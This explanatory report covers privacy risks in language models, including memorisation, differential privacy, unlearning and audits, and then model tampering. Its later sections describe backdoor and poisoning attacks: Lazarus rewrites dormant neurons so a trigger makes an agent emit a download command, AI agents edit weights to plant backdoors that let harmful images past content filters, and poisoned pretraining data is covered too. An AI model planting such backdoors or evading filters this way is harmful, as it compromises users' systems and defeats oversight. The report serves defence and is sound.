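*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The paper then compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with repeated runs of at least 50 tokens removed. In a million samples from each, the second model output about a twentieth as much training text as the first.

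Exact matching misses copies with small differences. A hospital might paste the same summary into a patient's notes at every visit and change only the date and the dose. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured the effect of such near-copies in *Mosaic Memory*. They planted invented passages of 100 tokens in books, ten times each, fine-tuned a model on the books, and ran a membership test on the passages. The test's AUC was 0.90 when all ten copies were identical. It was 0.87 when nine of the copies each had four tokens changed, and 0.68 when they each had 32 changed. For passages planted only once, the AUC was 0.59.

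Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get the copies past a tool that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens. Near-copies are also common in real data. In the Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of the repeated passages that Shilov and colleagues examined had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. In a later study by the same group, copies with 10% of their text altered contributed 60–80% as much to memorisation as exact copies (Imperial College London, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, 2026). Developers can also search for whole documents that are nearly identical, but this misses near-copies of a passage in otherwise different documents.

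Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records, which should not be in the data at all. A model rarely reproduces a passage it saw only once, but it could still reproduce a patient's record.

### What differential privacy promises

Scrubbing protects only data that the software recognises as personal, and deduplication protects only data that it recognises as repeated. Differential privacy limits how much each record can influence the model, whatever the record contains.

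Suppose a hospital could train a model on a dataset S and then again on S′, which is identical except that one patient's record is missing. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training process M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible models,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with S and S′ exchanged. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the definition in this form. In words, including the patient can make any outcome only slightly more or less likely.

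The parameter ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets how much the probabilities may differ. If ε is 0, the patient's record makes no difference, so the model can't learn anything from it. An outcome can become about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, 7.4 times as likely if ε is 2, and almost 3,000 times as likely if ε is 8.

The parameter δ (delta) allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. It has to be tiny, because a process that published one record, picked at random from n, would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

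The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any membership test divides the possible models into those for which it answers "member" and those for which it answers "non-member". Let O be the set of models that produce the answer "member". If the patient's record was in the training data, the chance of that answer is Pr[M(S) ∈ O], which is the true-positive rate. If the record was not, the chance is Pr[M(S′) ∈ O], which is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

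true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

which appears as a proposition in *That which we call private* (2019). With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, plus δ. Against an ordinary image classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack reached 8.4%, more than ten times that limit.

Exchanging S and S′ gives a matching limit on the records a test clears:

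1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that the two limits together are equivalent to the definition. For ε = 2, they still allow a test to be right about 88% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who needs to be sure about one person, because a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most 7.4, ignoring δ. If an insurer thought there was a 1% chance that a man was in an HIV dataset, a positive result could raise that estimate to at most 7%.

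At ε = 8, the first limit is useless for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because 2,981 × 0.1% is more than 100%. Models trained with this privacy budget may still resist known attacks well, but the mathematics no longer guarantees much protection against the attacks that matter most.

The limits hold for every possible test, including tests not yet invented and tests by someone who can read all the model's weights. They do not prevent inferences that would work even if the person's record were left out of the training data, such as those in the warfarin attack.

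### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

A model normally learns from one batch of records at a time. For each batch, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. DP-SGD, the private version of this method, changes the procedure as follows.

1. The program picks each batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
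2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch, so that it can control each record's influence.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length ‖g‖ is more than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C by multiplying it by C ÷ ‖g‖.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
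5. It divides the noisy total by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. It keeps an account of the privacy lost over all the steps and stops before the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1. A typical patient's gradient might have length 0.5, and the program leaves it unchanged. A patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms might produce a gradient of length 8, which the program multiplies by 1/8. Without clipping, that patient could change the weights sixteen times as much as the typical one. Because clipping prevents any patient from changing the total by more than 1, the developer knows how much noise is needed to hide whether a particular patient's data was used.

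The noise is the same size however many records are in the batch, while the useful part of the gradients adds up. Very large batches therefore make the noise relatively small, but they require much more computation. Google trained its language model VaultGemma this way, using 100,000 batches of about 518,000 text sequences each. The noise multiplier was 0.61, according to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025).

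Noise of that size hides a sequence only from someone who doesn't know which batches contained it. The training collection has about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, and the program used it about four times in the whole run. An observer's uncertainty about which batches those were makes the privacy loss per step much smaller than it would be with the noise alone. Google's accounting software combined the losses over all 100,000 steps into a total ε of at most 2.

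### VaultGemma

Google publicly released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, in September 2025. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. That δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, so in theory it would permit a process that publishes one of them. Noisy gradient descent doesn't fail in this way, because its δ covers unlikely draws of the noise.

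The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

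Google says private training now gives results like those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma was clearly worse than GPT-2. Even the best of these scores comes from a model that is very small by 2026 standards, and no larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since. Sinha's June 2026 Google talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still presented VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale.

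### Why a guarantee per sequence may not cover a person

The guarantee protects individual sequences, but a person can appear in many. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain information about it.

The protection weakens quickly as a person's text appears in more sequences. Removing two sequences from the data is like removing one and then another, so the factor e^ε applies twice, and k sequences have a combined budget of kε. For VaultGemma, an attacker trying to detect a person's text at a false-positive rate of 0.1% can achieve a true-positive rate of at most 0.74% if the person appears in one sequence. The limit rises to about 5.5% for two sequences and 40% for three, and there is no useful limit for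 four.

Someone mentioned in only one document may also be in this position, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times to give more weight to good sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, and checked whether it produced the next 50. It did so exactly for 7.6% of the passages. The rate was 10.9% for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights trained on similar data without differential privacy, and 10.7% for a Llama model of about VaultGemma's size.

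Private training therefore seems to have reduced the copying of often-repeated text by only about 30%. Part of the difference from Gemma 2 may be due to Gemma 2's larger size. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that VaultGemma had trained on all of these passages, because Google has not published the data. These results do not violate the privacy guarantee, which does not cover repeated text.

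A developer can instead make the guarantee apply to each person by grouping everything that person wrote and clipping the group's total influence. Sinha and McKenna call this the better choice where developers can link data to users. This method suits a company's email archive better than the open web, where nobody knows which pages concern the same person.

### The cost in facts

Noise added during training to protect privacy hides rare facts whether or not they are private. A patient's diagnosis and an uncommon side effect of a drug may each appear in only a handful of records, and the training process cannot suppress the diagnosis while keeping the side effect.

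Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy tend to make false statements in place of facts they did not learn. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI products and related subjects that mostly did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then asked for an article on each subject and had a program check its claims against the real article. The real articles supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8, which gives stronger privacy. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 appears to have taught the model nothing accurate about these subjects.

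Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the ε = 16 model's articles than in the ordinary model's. VaultGemma was likewise less accurate than ordinary Gemma models. The usual quality check, which measures how well a model predicts the text of an article, could miss this problem. In many cases, the private model did better on that check than the ordinary model but still got more facts wrong in its own articles. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times in the data before a private model learned it. A hospital considering private training should therefore test whether the model's statements are true as well as whether its text is fluent.

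### Private fine-tuning

Training a model from scratch with differential privacy is expensive, so a company may prefer to take an existing model and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on private data. Free tools for this include JAX-Privacy, the library used to train VaultGemma. Balle and McKenna (2025) announced version 1.0 of the library in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

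The choice of starting data affects the result. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing a blend of public text that suits the private task. On the Enron emails, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for each user, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% compared with an equal mix of all the public sources.

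Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since it may already have memorised personal details from its original training. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) found that private fine-tuning greatly reduced leaks of personal details but did not end them, and recommended combining it with scrubbing. For example, a scrubber can easily catch a phone number that appears in forty emails, but a privacy guarantee for each email can't cover it.

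### Filters, hidden probabilities and query limits

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It may look for patterns, such as anything shaped like a phone number, or for long matches with the training text. A provider can add one without retraining the model. But a pattern filter may block a clinic's own phone number, and a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a passage with a few words changed. Like alignment, filters leave the memorised text in the weights, as Furukawa and Oprea point out.

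Hiding the model's probabilities hinders the membership attacks that need them, including the likelihood-ratio attack. It does much less against extraction, which can work from the model's text output alone. Showing only some of the probabilities protects little. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of medical conversations and attacked it through an interface that shows only the 20 most likely next tokens. Given only a person's name and 50 guesses, the attack found the right email address in 13.2% of cases. It succeeded in 5.5% of cases against the model before fine-tuning, because some addresses are easy to guess from a name.

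Query limits make large-scale extraction slower and more expensive. They help less when the attacker wants one passage and needs only a few tries. When Diwan and colleagues tried each passage five times, the share they recovered from VaultGemma rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. An attacker may also be able to spread queries over several accounts.

All three measures fail completely once the weights are public, because anyone running their own copy can simply leave them out.

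### Can a model unlearn a record?

Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for its deletion. The most reliable method is to delete the record and retrain from scratch, but for a large model this may cost millions of dollars for each batch of requests. Faster methods adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. With these methods, it is hard to verify that the information is gone, since a model may stop producing a passage while its weights still hold most of what is needed to produce it.

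Experiments on ordinary forgetting suggest that a model can retain text it has stopped producing. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared once, and tested at regular intervals which addresses they could extract. Models often stopped producing an address they had produced earlier. Some of these addresses came back after further training on text that shared words with them but did not contain them. They also cite research in which adding random noise to a model's weights made it produce memorised text that it had not produced before.

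These models forgot the addresses during normal training, without any attempt to erase them. A method designed for erasure might do better. Still, the results show that a model's failure to produce a passage is poor evidence that the passage is gone. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its developer has to assume that someone will.

Even full retraining to honour one person's deletion request can expose somebody else. When Borkar and colleagues removed some people's addresses from the data and trained again, other people's addresses became extractable. A developer should therefore repeat its privacy tests on everyone who remains in the data.

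Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of the person who requested it. Borkar and colleagues cite work in which it made membership inference more successful. Someone who has the model from before and after a deletion can look for records on which the two versions behave differently. Few outsiders will have saved enough of a hosted model's old answers to try this, but anyone who kept the old checkpoint of an open-weight model can.

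### How a privacy audit works

In a privacy audit, the developer or an outside examiner attacks the model to measure how much it leaks. The most controlled audits use invented records, often called canaries, that the auditor adds to the training data. A canary might be a fictional patient with a random phone number. Because the auditor knows which canaries were added, these audits avoid the mismatched samples that made many earlier tests of membership inference unreliable.

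An audit can also check a claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 small models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and a test flags 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The true-positive rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so ε must be at least about ln 20, or 3.0, allowing for sampling error. If the developer claimed ε = 2, the training code almost certainly contains a mistake.

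Training a large language model 2,000 times is impractical, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* describes newer audits that need only one training run. The auditor prepares many test records and includes a random subset of them in the training data, and the rest serve as a comparison group. After training, the auditor guesses which records the model saw. If the claimed ε of 2 is correct, no more than about 88% of the guesses should be right, apart from luck, so 950 correct guesses out of 1,000 would be strong evidence against the claim.

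Audits of copied text also need a comparison group, because a model may correctly complete a passage it hasn't memorized if the passage is predictable or repeats something in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends testing similar passages that the model can't have seen. In one comparison, capable models reproduced the unseen passages at essentially the same rate as the training passages, because they were copying text already in the prompt.

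### SACRO-ML and PANAME

Hospitals and government agencies often let researchers use confidential records only inside a secure computer system called a trusted research environment. Researchers who train a model there have to show that it doesn't disclose information about the people in the data before they can take it out. SACRO-ML, a set of open-source tools, checks for such disclosure by running membership inference attacks, including the likelihood-ratio attack.

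That attack requires dozens of reference models for every model under review, which is a problem for a facility that has to check many models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* looked for a warning sign in the weights themselves that needs less computation. It used SACRO-ML to attack small neural networks, with 64 reference models for each. A statistic called stable rank, which is higher when a network's weights still look random, predicted the attack's overall success better than the generalization gap did. Computing it requires no training data or extra models. A different statistic worked better at low false-positive rates. The same researchers had earlier found simple warning signs for models based on decision trees. The models these signs flagged were usually risky, but the signs missed many other risky models, so a facility can use them to reject a model early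 but not to clear one for release.

In France, the data-protection regulator CNIL is leading a project to make such tests easier for companies. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) explains that most published attacks are research code, scattered over a large literature, and that there is no standard way to run them. The project began in June 2025 and is due to run until the end of 2026. PEReN, a state body, is developing a software library that will be at least partly open source. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research programme called IPoP are contributing expertise, and the partners plan trials with government agencies and industry. One reason for the project is that a company arguing that data-protection law does not apply to its model may need evidence that the model resists privacy attacks.

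### Why a clean audit is not proof of safety

An audit measures how well particular attacks worked on particular records. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that this gives only a lower bound on ε. If the best attack an auditor tries implies that ε is at least 0.5, the true value could still be 5, and a better attack might reveal it. Only a proof about the training process can give an upper bound, and the proof holds only if the code implements that process correctly.

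The result of a leakage test depends heavily on which passages are tested. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, and the model could not complete any of them, even approximately. Diwan and colleagues got their 7.6% with nearly the same test, but they chose passages with many copies in the training data. Google's sample was spread evenly over the data's sources, so it probably consisted mostly of passages that appear only once, which even ordinary models seldom reproduce.

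A large random sample can also miss rare leaks in a huge collection. If an auditor tests a million randomly chosen sequences and finds no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at the 95% confidence level. In a collection of 12.7 billion sequences, that would be about 38,000 leaking sequences. These may well involve the people with the most unusual records, so an auditor should test outliers and repeated sequences separately.

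An audit result can also go out of date. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, up to a third of the extracted addresses could not be extracted soon after the model trained on them. They became extractable only after the model trained on other people's details, often those of people with the same first name. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stayed hidden. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its customer list could therefore expose someone from the original training data, and it would not find out by auditing only its own customers' records.

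## How can someone with access to a model's files change what it does?

An attacker who can write to a model's files, or get people to download an altered copy, can change what the model does. Altered weights change the model's answers, and so can changes to the smaller files that accompany the weights, such as adapters and chat templates. An attacker can also put malicious code in a model file, which runs on the computer that loads the file.

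### Who can alter the files

Anyone can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, points out that many people who run such models download a version that someone other than the developer has compressed to fit a smaller computer, fine-tuned for a particular task or merged with another model. Because altered copies are normal on model-sharing sites, a malicious one doesn't stand out. The attacker can also pick an account name that differs from a well-known developer's by a single letter.

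An insider with write access to the weights can change a model before its release, even a closed model that outsiders can't download. An intruder can gain the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). After a break-in like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an intruder might be able to replace a file under the real developer's name, so even users who made sure to choose the official release would get the altered file.

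Banerjee, writing for the policy institute IAPS, says an attacker might build a systematic political bias, a basic backdoor, or a secret loyalty to some person or group into a model. A bias affects ordinary answers, so testers are more likely to notice it than a backdoor. Banerjee also observes that victims of sabotage rarely want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare.

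### Code hidden in a model file

A checkpoint only needs to hold numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. For years, people usually saved models built with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore as risky as running an untrusted program. The attacker's code runs before anyone uses the model, and it can then load the model normally so that nothing seems wrong.

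In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two more that the site's scanner had not flagged. Scanners look for suspicious instructions, and an attacker can try different ways of disguising those instructions until the scanner misses them.

Safer formats store no instructions. Hugging Face's Safetensors format holds only the weights and a short description of their names and dimensions, which the loading program reads without running any code from the file. Since 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default rejected pickle instructions outside a short approved list. Neither measure protects a user who agrees to run other code from the same source, and some models work only if the user runs the Python files that come with them.

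Formats such as Safetensors don't protect against altered weights. A backdoored model's weights are numbers, just like a clean model's, so Safetensors will store them and a malware scanner will find nothing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a model has "learned a conditional instruction" and doesn't execute malicious code.

### Adapters and chat templates

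People who fine-tune a model with LoRA often share only the added weights, in a small file called an adapter. A company might examine its base model thoroughly and then load an adapter from an unknown publisher. While loaded, the adapter influences every answer the model gives, so it can carry a backdoor even though the base model's weights are unchanged.

An attacker can also change a model's behavior by editing its chat template. In many systems the template is a small program, so an edited template at a clinic could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to conversations about a certain illness, which would work as a backdoor. Unlike weights, a template is short enough for a person to read, but few users read it. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, the template is usually in the same file as the weights.

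An attacker can also use a template to attack the computer directly if the software that runs the template doesn't restrict what it can do. In 2024 a researcher found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, a widely used package for running models, and its maintainers fixed it. The weights in a GGUF file are only numbers, so storing weights safely would not have prevented the attack.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known early demonstration of altered weights is PoisonGPT. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used an existing method for changing a single fact in a model to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. One altered fact hardly affects a benchmark score, which is based on hundreds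 or thousands of questions.

PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could discover the false answer. The harm was also limited to misleading whoever read the answer. Later attacks hide the change better and target models that can take actions.

### Dormant neurons

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues published Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. A neuron in a language model is a small group of weights that responds to certain patterns in the text. Lazarus alters neurons in the last layer, where a neuron's response directly raises or lowers the probabilities of possible next tokens.

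Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Models seem to have plenty of them. In two of the three models they studied, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer at once with little effect. They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence κ, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. On average,

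change in the probability of any next token ≤ √(κ ÷ 2)

With 128 neurons off, κ was still below 0.001, so the average change was at most about 2.2 percentage points.

The attack changes the weights of some of these neurons so that they force the model to write the attacker's chosen text when the trigger appears, with roughly one neuron for each token. The model otherwise behaves normally because these neurons contributed little to its output before the attack, and their new weights keep them nearly inactive until the trigger appears.

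The trigger can be an ordinary phrase in a user's request or in text that the model reads while working. An attacker could choose one that occurs only at a particular organisation. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't catch it, because the filter checks for hostile instructions and the phrase contains none.

### Why a short command is enough

Seven tokens are only a few words, which would do little harm in a chatbot's answer. But an AI agent is connected to tools, and the software around the model runs some of its output as commands. One short command can make the computer download and start a much longer program from the attacker, who then no longer needs the model.

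The downloaded program has the same permissions as the agent. It might read private files, copy passwords and send both to the attacker. The damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit. Zeng and colleagues warn that two widely used open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, by default give the model access to commands, the network and the user's credentials.

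Limiting those permissions protects an organisation even if it never discovers the backdoor. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises running an agent's commands in an isolated environment, restricting its outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. For example, if a clinic's agent can contact only the appointment system, a command to download a program from elsewhere will fail. However, the agent also can't look anything up on the web, and staff have to spend time on approvals.

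### How reliably Lazarus worked

The main tests used recordings of agents at work. For recordings that contained the trigger, the researchers checked whether the altered model predicted the attacker's complete text. For the rest, they checked whether the model predicted the text anyway.

| Model | Neurons rewritten | Recordings used to prepare the edit | Triggered tests that produced the full text |
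|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Nemotron-Terminal-8B is an NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights and more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer. With only 23 recordings, the edit worked in at least 98.8% of triggered tests, whether the trigger was in the user's request or appeared later in the task. Using more recordings mainly helped preserve the model's ordinary predictions.

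None of the roughly 2,100 ordinary recordings in each test produced the attacker's text, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles many recordings might occasionally produce the text without being triggered, which would give its owner a chance to notice.

Results on Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion weights, were clearly weaker. The two models differ in design as well as size, so the experiment doesn't establish that larger models are harder to alter. A backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous, because an agent may encounter the trigger repeatedly.

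Ordinary tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with the Qwen model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and two altered versions completed 37 each. Each model tried every task only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be luck. On competition mathematics, the altered versions' single-answer scores were 0 to about 4 percentage points lower.

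An attacker also has to know something about the software around the model, since each agent program expects commands in its own format. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of the Qwen model to several formats at once. The edited model produced a correctly formatted command in 75% and 26% of tests with two agent programs that used those formats, and in 40% of tests with a third whose format was new. Publishing an altered copy for anyone to use would therefore be less reliable than attacking a system the attacker knows.

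These percentages measure what a model would write at particular points in a recording, not how many attacks would succeed from start to finish against agents acting freely. Pogorelec adds that Microsoft has not observed attackers using the technique. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when they inspect the weights.

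### AI models that write backdoors

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, found the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5, and the researchers spent the following months testing it and developing defences. By November, other researchers had shown that language models can read and edit another model's weights when someone describes the desired change in plain words, a method they call weight-space programming. It can repair faults, and three studies that month found that it can also create backdoors.

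*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) set the hardest conditions. Five general-purpose models each received a target model's weights and a description of the backdoor to add. They had no examples from the target's task and could not run the target to check their changes. All five succeeded on a small network that reads handwritten digits, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights. Four succeeded on a network that classifies photographs, and only Astra did on a small language model that sorts news articles.

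Some of the other editors damaged the models they altered. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash put a backdoor in the photograph classifier, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to 69%, which anyone testing it would have noticed. Astra's version was still 90.5% accurate. The four other editors failed on the news model. With their edits, the trigger worked in at most 3.5% of cases, and two of them also made the model much less accurate.

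An AI model doesn't have to be among the most capable to write backdoors for language models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a version of the same DeepSeek model in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, where it could run the target, look at labelled examples and revise its edits. Over 18 sessions on three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, its backdoors made the models misjudge favourable reviews in 99.2% of triggered tests on average. The figure was 97.6% for a kind of review that the DeepSeek model had not worked with. The targets and tasks differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so the comparison isn't exact, but the chance to test and revise probably explains much of the improvement. An attacker who has the weights would also have that chance.

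The backdoors were less precise than the averages indicate, sometimes responding to text that only resembled the trigger. In a typical run, the most disruptive similar text raised the error rate by 3 or 4 percentage points on reviews like those used for editing. In one run, it raised the rate by 17 points on reviews of the other kind. Overall accuracy can hide this effect, because an edit that makes a model classify more of the favourable reviews as unfavourable may also make it classify more of the unfavourable ones correctly. Testers should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

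In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) next attacked models that interpret images. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 altered three models that screen images for harmful content, so that a pattern too faint for people to see made them rate a harmful image as safe. The Opus agent also altered two models that read text in pictures, so that the pattern made them return the attacker's answer whatever the document contained. An attacker could use the first kind of backdoor to get banned images past a website's filter, and the second to falsify the total read from a scanned receipt.

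| Study | Models altered | Success when the trigger was present | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Digit reader, photograph classifier, small language model | 100% on all three for GPT-6 Astra; the other four editors failed on the language model | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Three small language models | 99.2% on average | $1.74 on average |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Three image-screening models | 93–100% | $10–29 |
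| Dabholkar and colleagues | Two text-reading models | 78–100% | $10 and $21 |

The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* changed no more than 0.023% of any model's weights, and the altered models did almost exactly as well as the originals on ordinary images. Each successful run on the image-screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. The sessions in Liu and colleagues' study averaged about 17 minutes.

The image backdoors failed most often on tall, narrow pictures. One text-reading model gave the attacker's exact answer for every receipt of ordinary proportions but for only 55% of those two to three times as tall as they were wide. For the other 45%, it still returned a garbled version of the attacker's answer instead of the correct one.

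Compressing an altered model's weights, which many people do to save memory, did not reliably remove backdoors. Dabholkar and colleagues found that some backdoors survived intact. In most other cases, compression disabled the backdoor but also caused the model to make errors on ordinary images, which would at least alert its users.

Anthropic's safety filter stopped only one of the eight reported runs, and a filter on a hosted service can't stop someone who runs an editing model on their own machine. The target models in the studies were small, with at most about 4.3 billion weights each. Wang and colleagues also lacked complete records of failed attempts, so nobody can work out from their results how often a new request would succeed. Even so, planting a backdoor in a small model no longer requires much money or a specialist's knowledge of neural networks. Getting write access, or persuading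 people to download the altered copy, may now be the harder part.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't reach the finished weights may still be able to plant examples in the training data that teach the model a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. Smaller models did so less often. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

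Later stages of training are also vulnerable. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company that builds on a poisoned checkpoint may not be able to fix it with its own safety training. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

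Poisoning is slower and less certain than editing. Someone who plants text on the web has to wait for a developer to collect it and train a model, and can't adjust the result afterwards. Someone editing a model can test each change within minutes. But poisoning is harder to trace in the weights. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the news model on poisoned data, 99.84% of its weights changed, compared with 0.02% when Astra edited the same model. Both backdoors worked every time. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes nearly every weight, so the poisoned model would not stand out when compared with its original.

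If the developer's training data was poisoned, no clean original exists for comparison. The developer would release the backdoored model as the official version, and a valid signature would confirm only that nobody had changed the model since it was signed.

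## Can a model be altered while it is serving users?

An operator can load a sound checkpoint with a valid signature and still end up serving an altered model. While the model runs, someone can change its serving settings, break into the server program, or corrupt the weights and KV cache in GPU memory. None of this changes the checkpoint on disk, so anyone who inspects it afterwards will find nothing wrong.

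### The change to Grok's system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest part to change, because it is plain text and the model follows a new version at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish the technical details.

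xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who changed Grok's prompt got round it. The company said it would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, publish its system prompts on GitHub, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

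Users noticed the May change within a day because the replies were so out of place. A less obvious edit, such as one telling a clinic's chatbot to favour one brand of painkiller, could go unnoticed for much longer.

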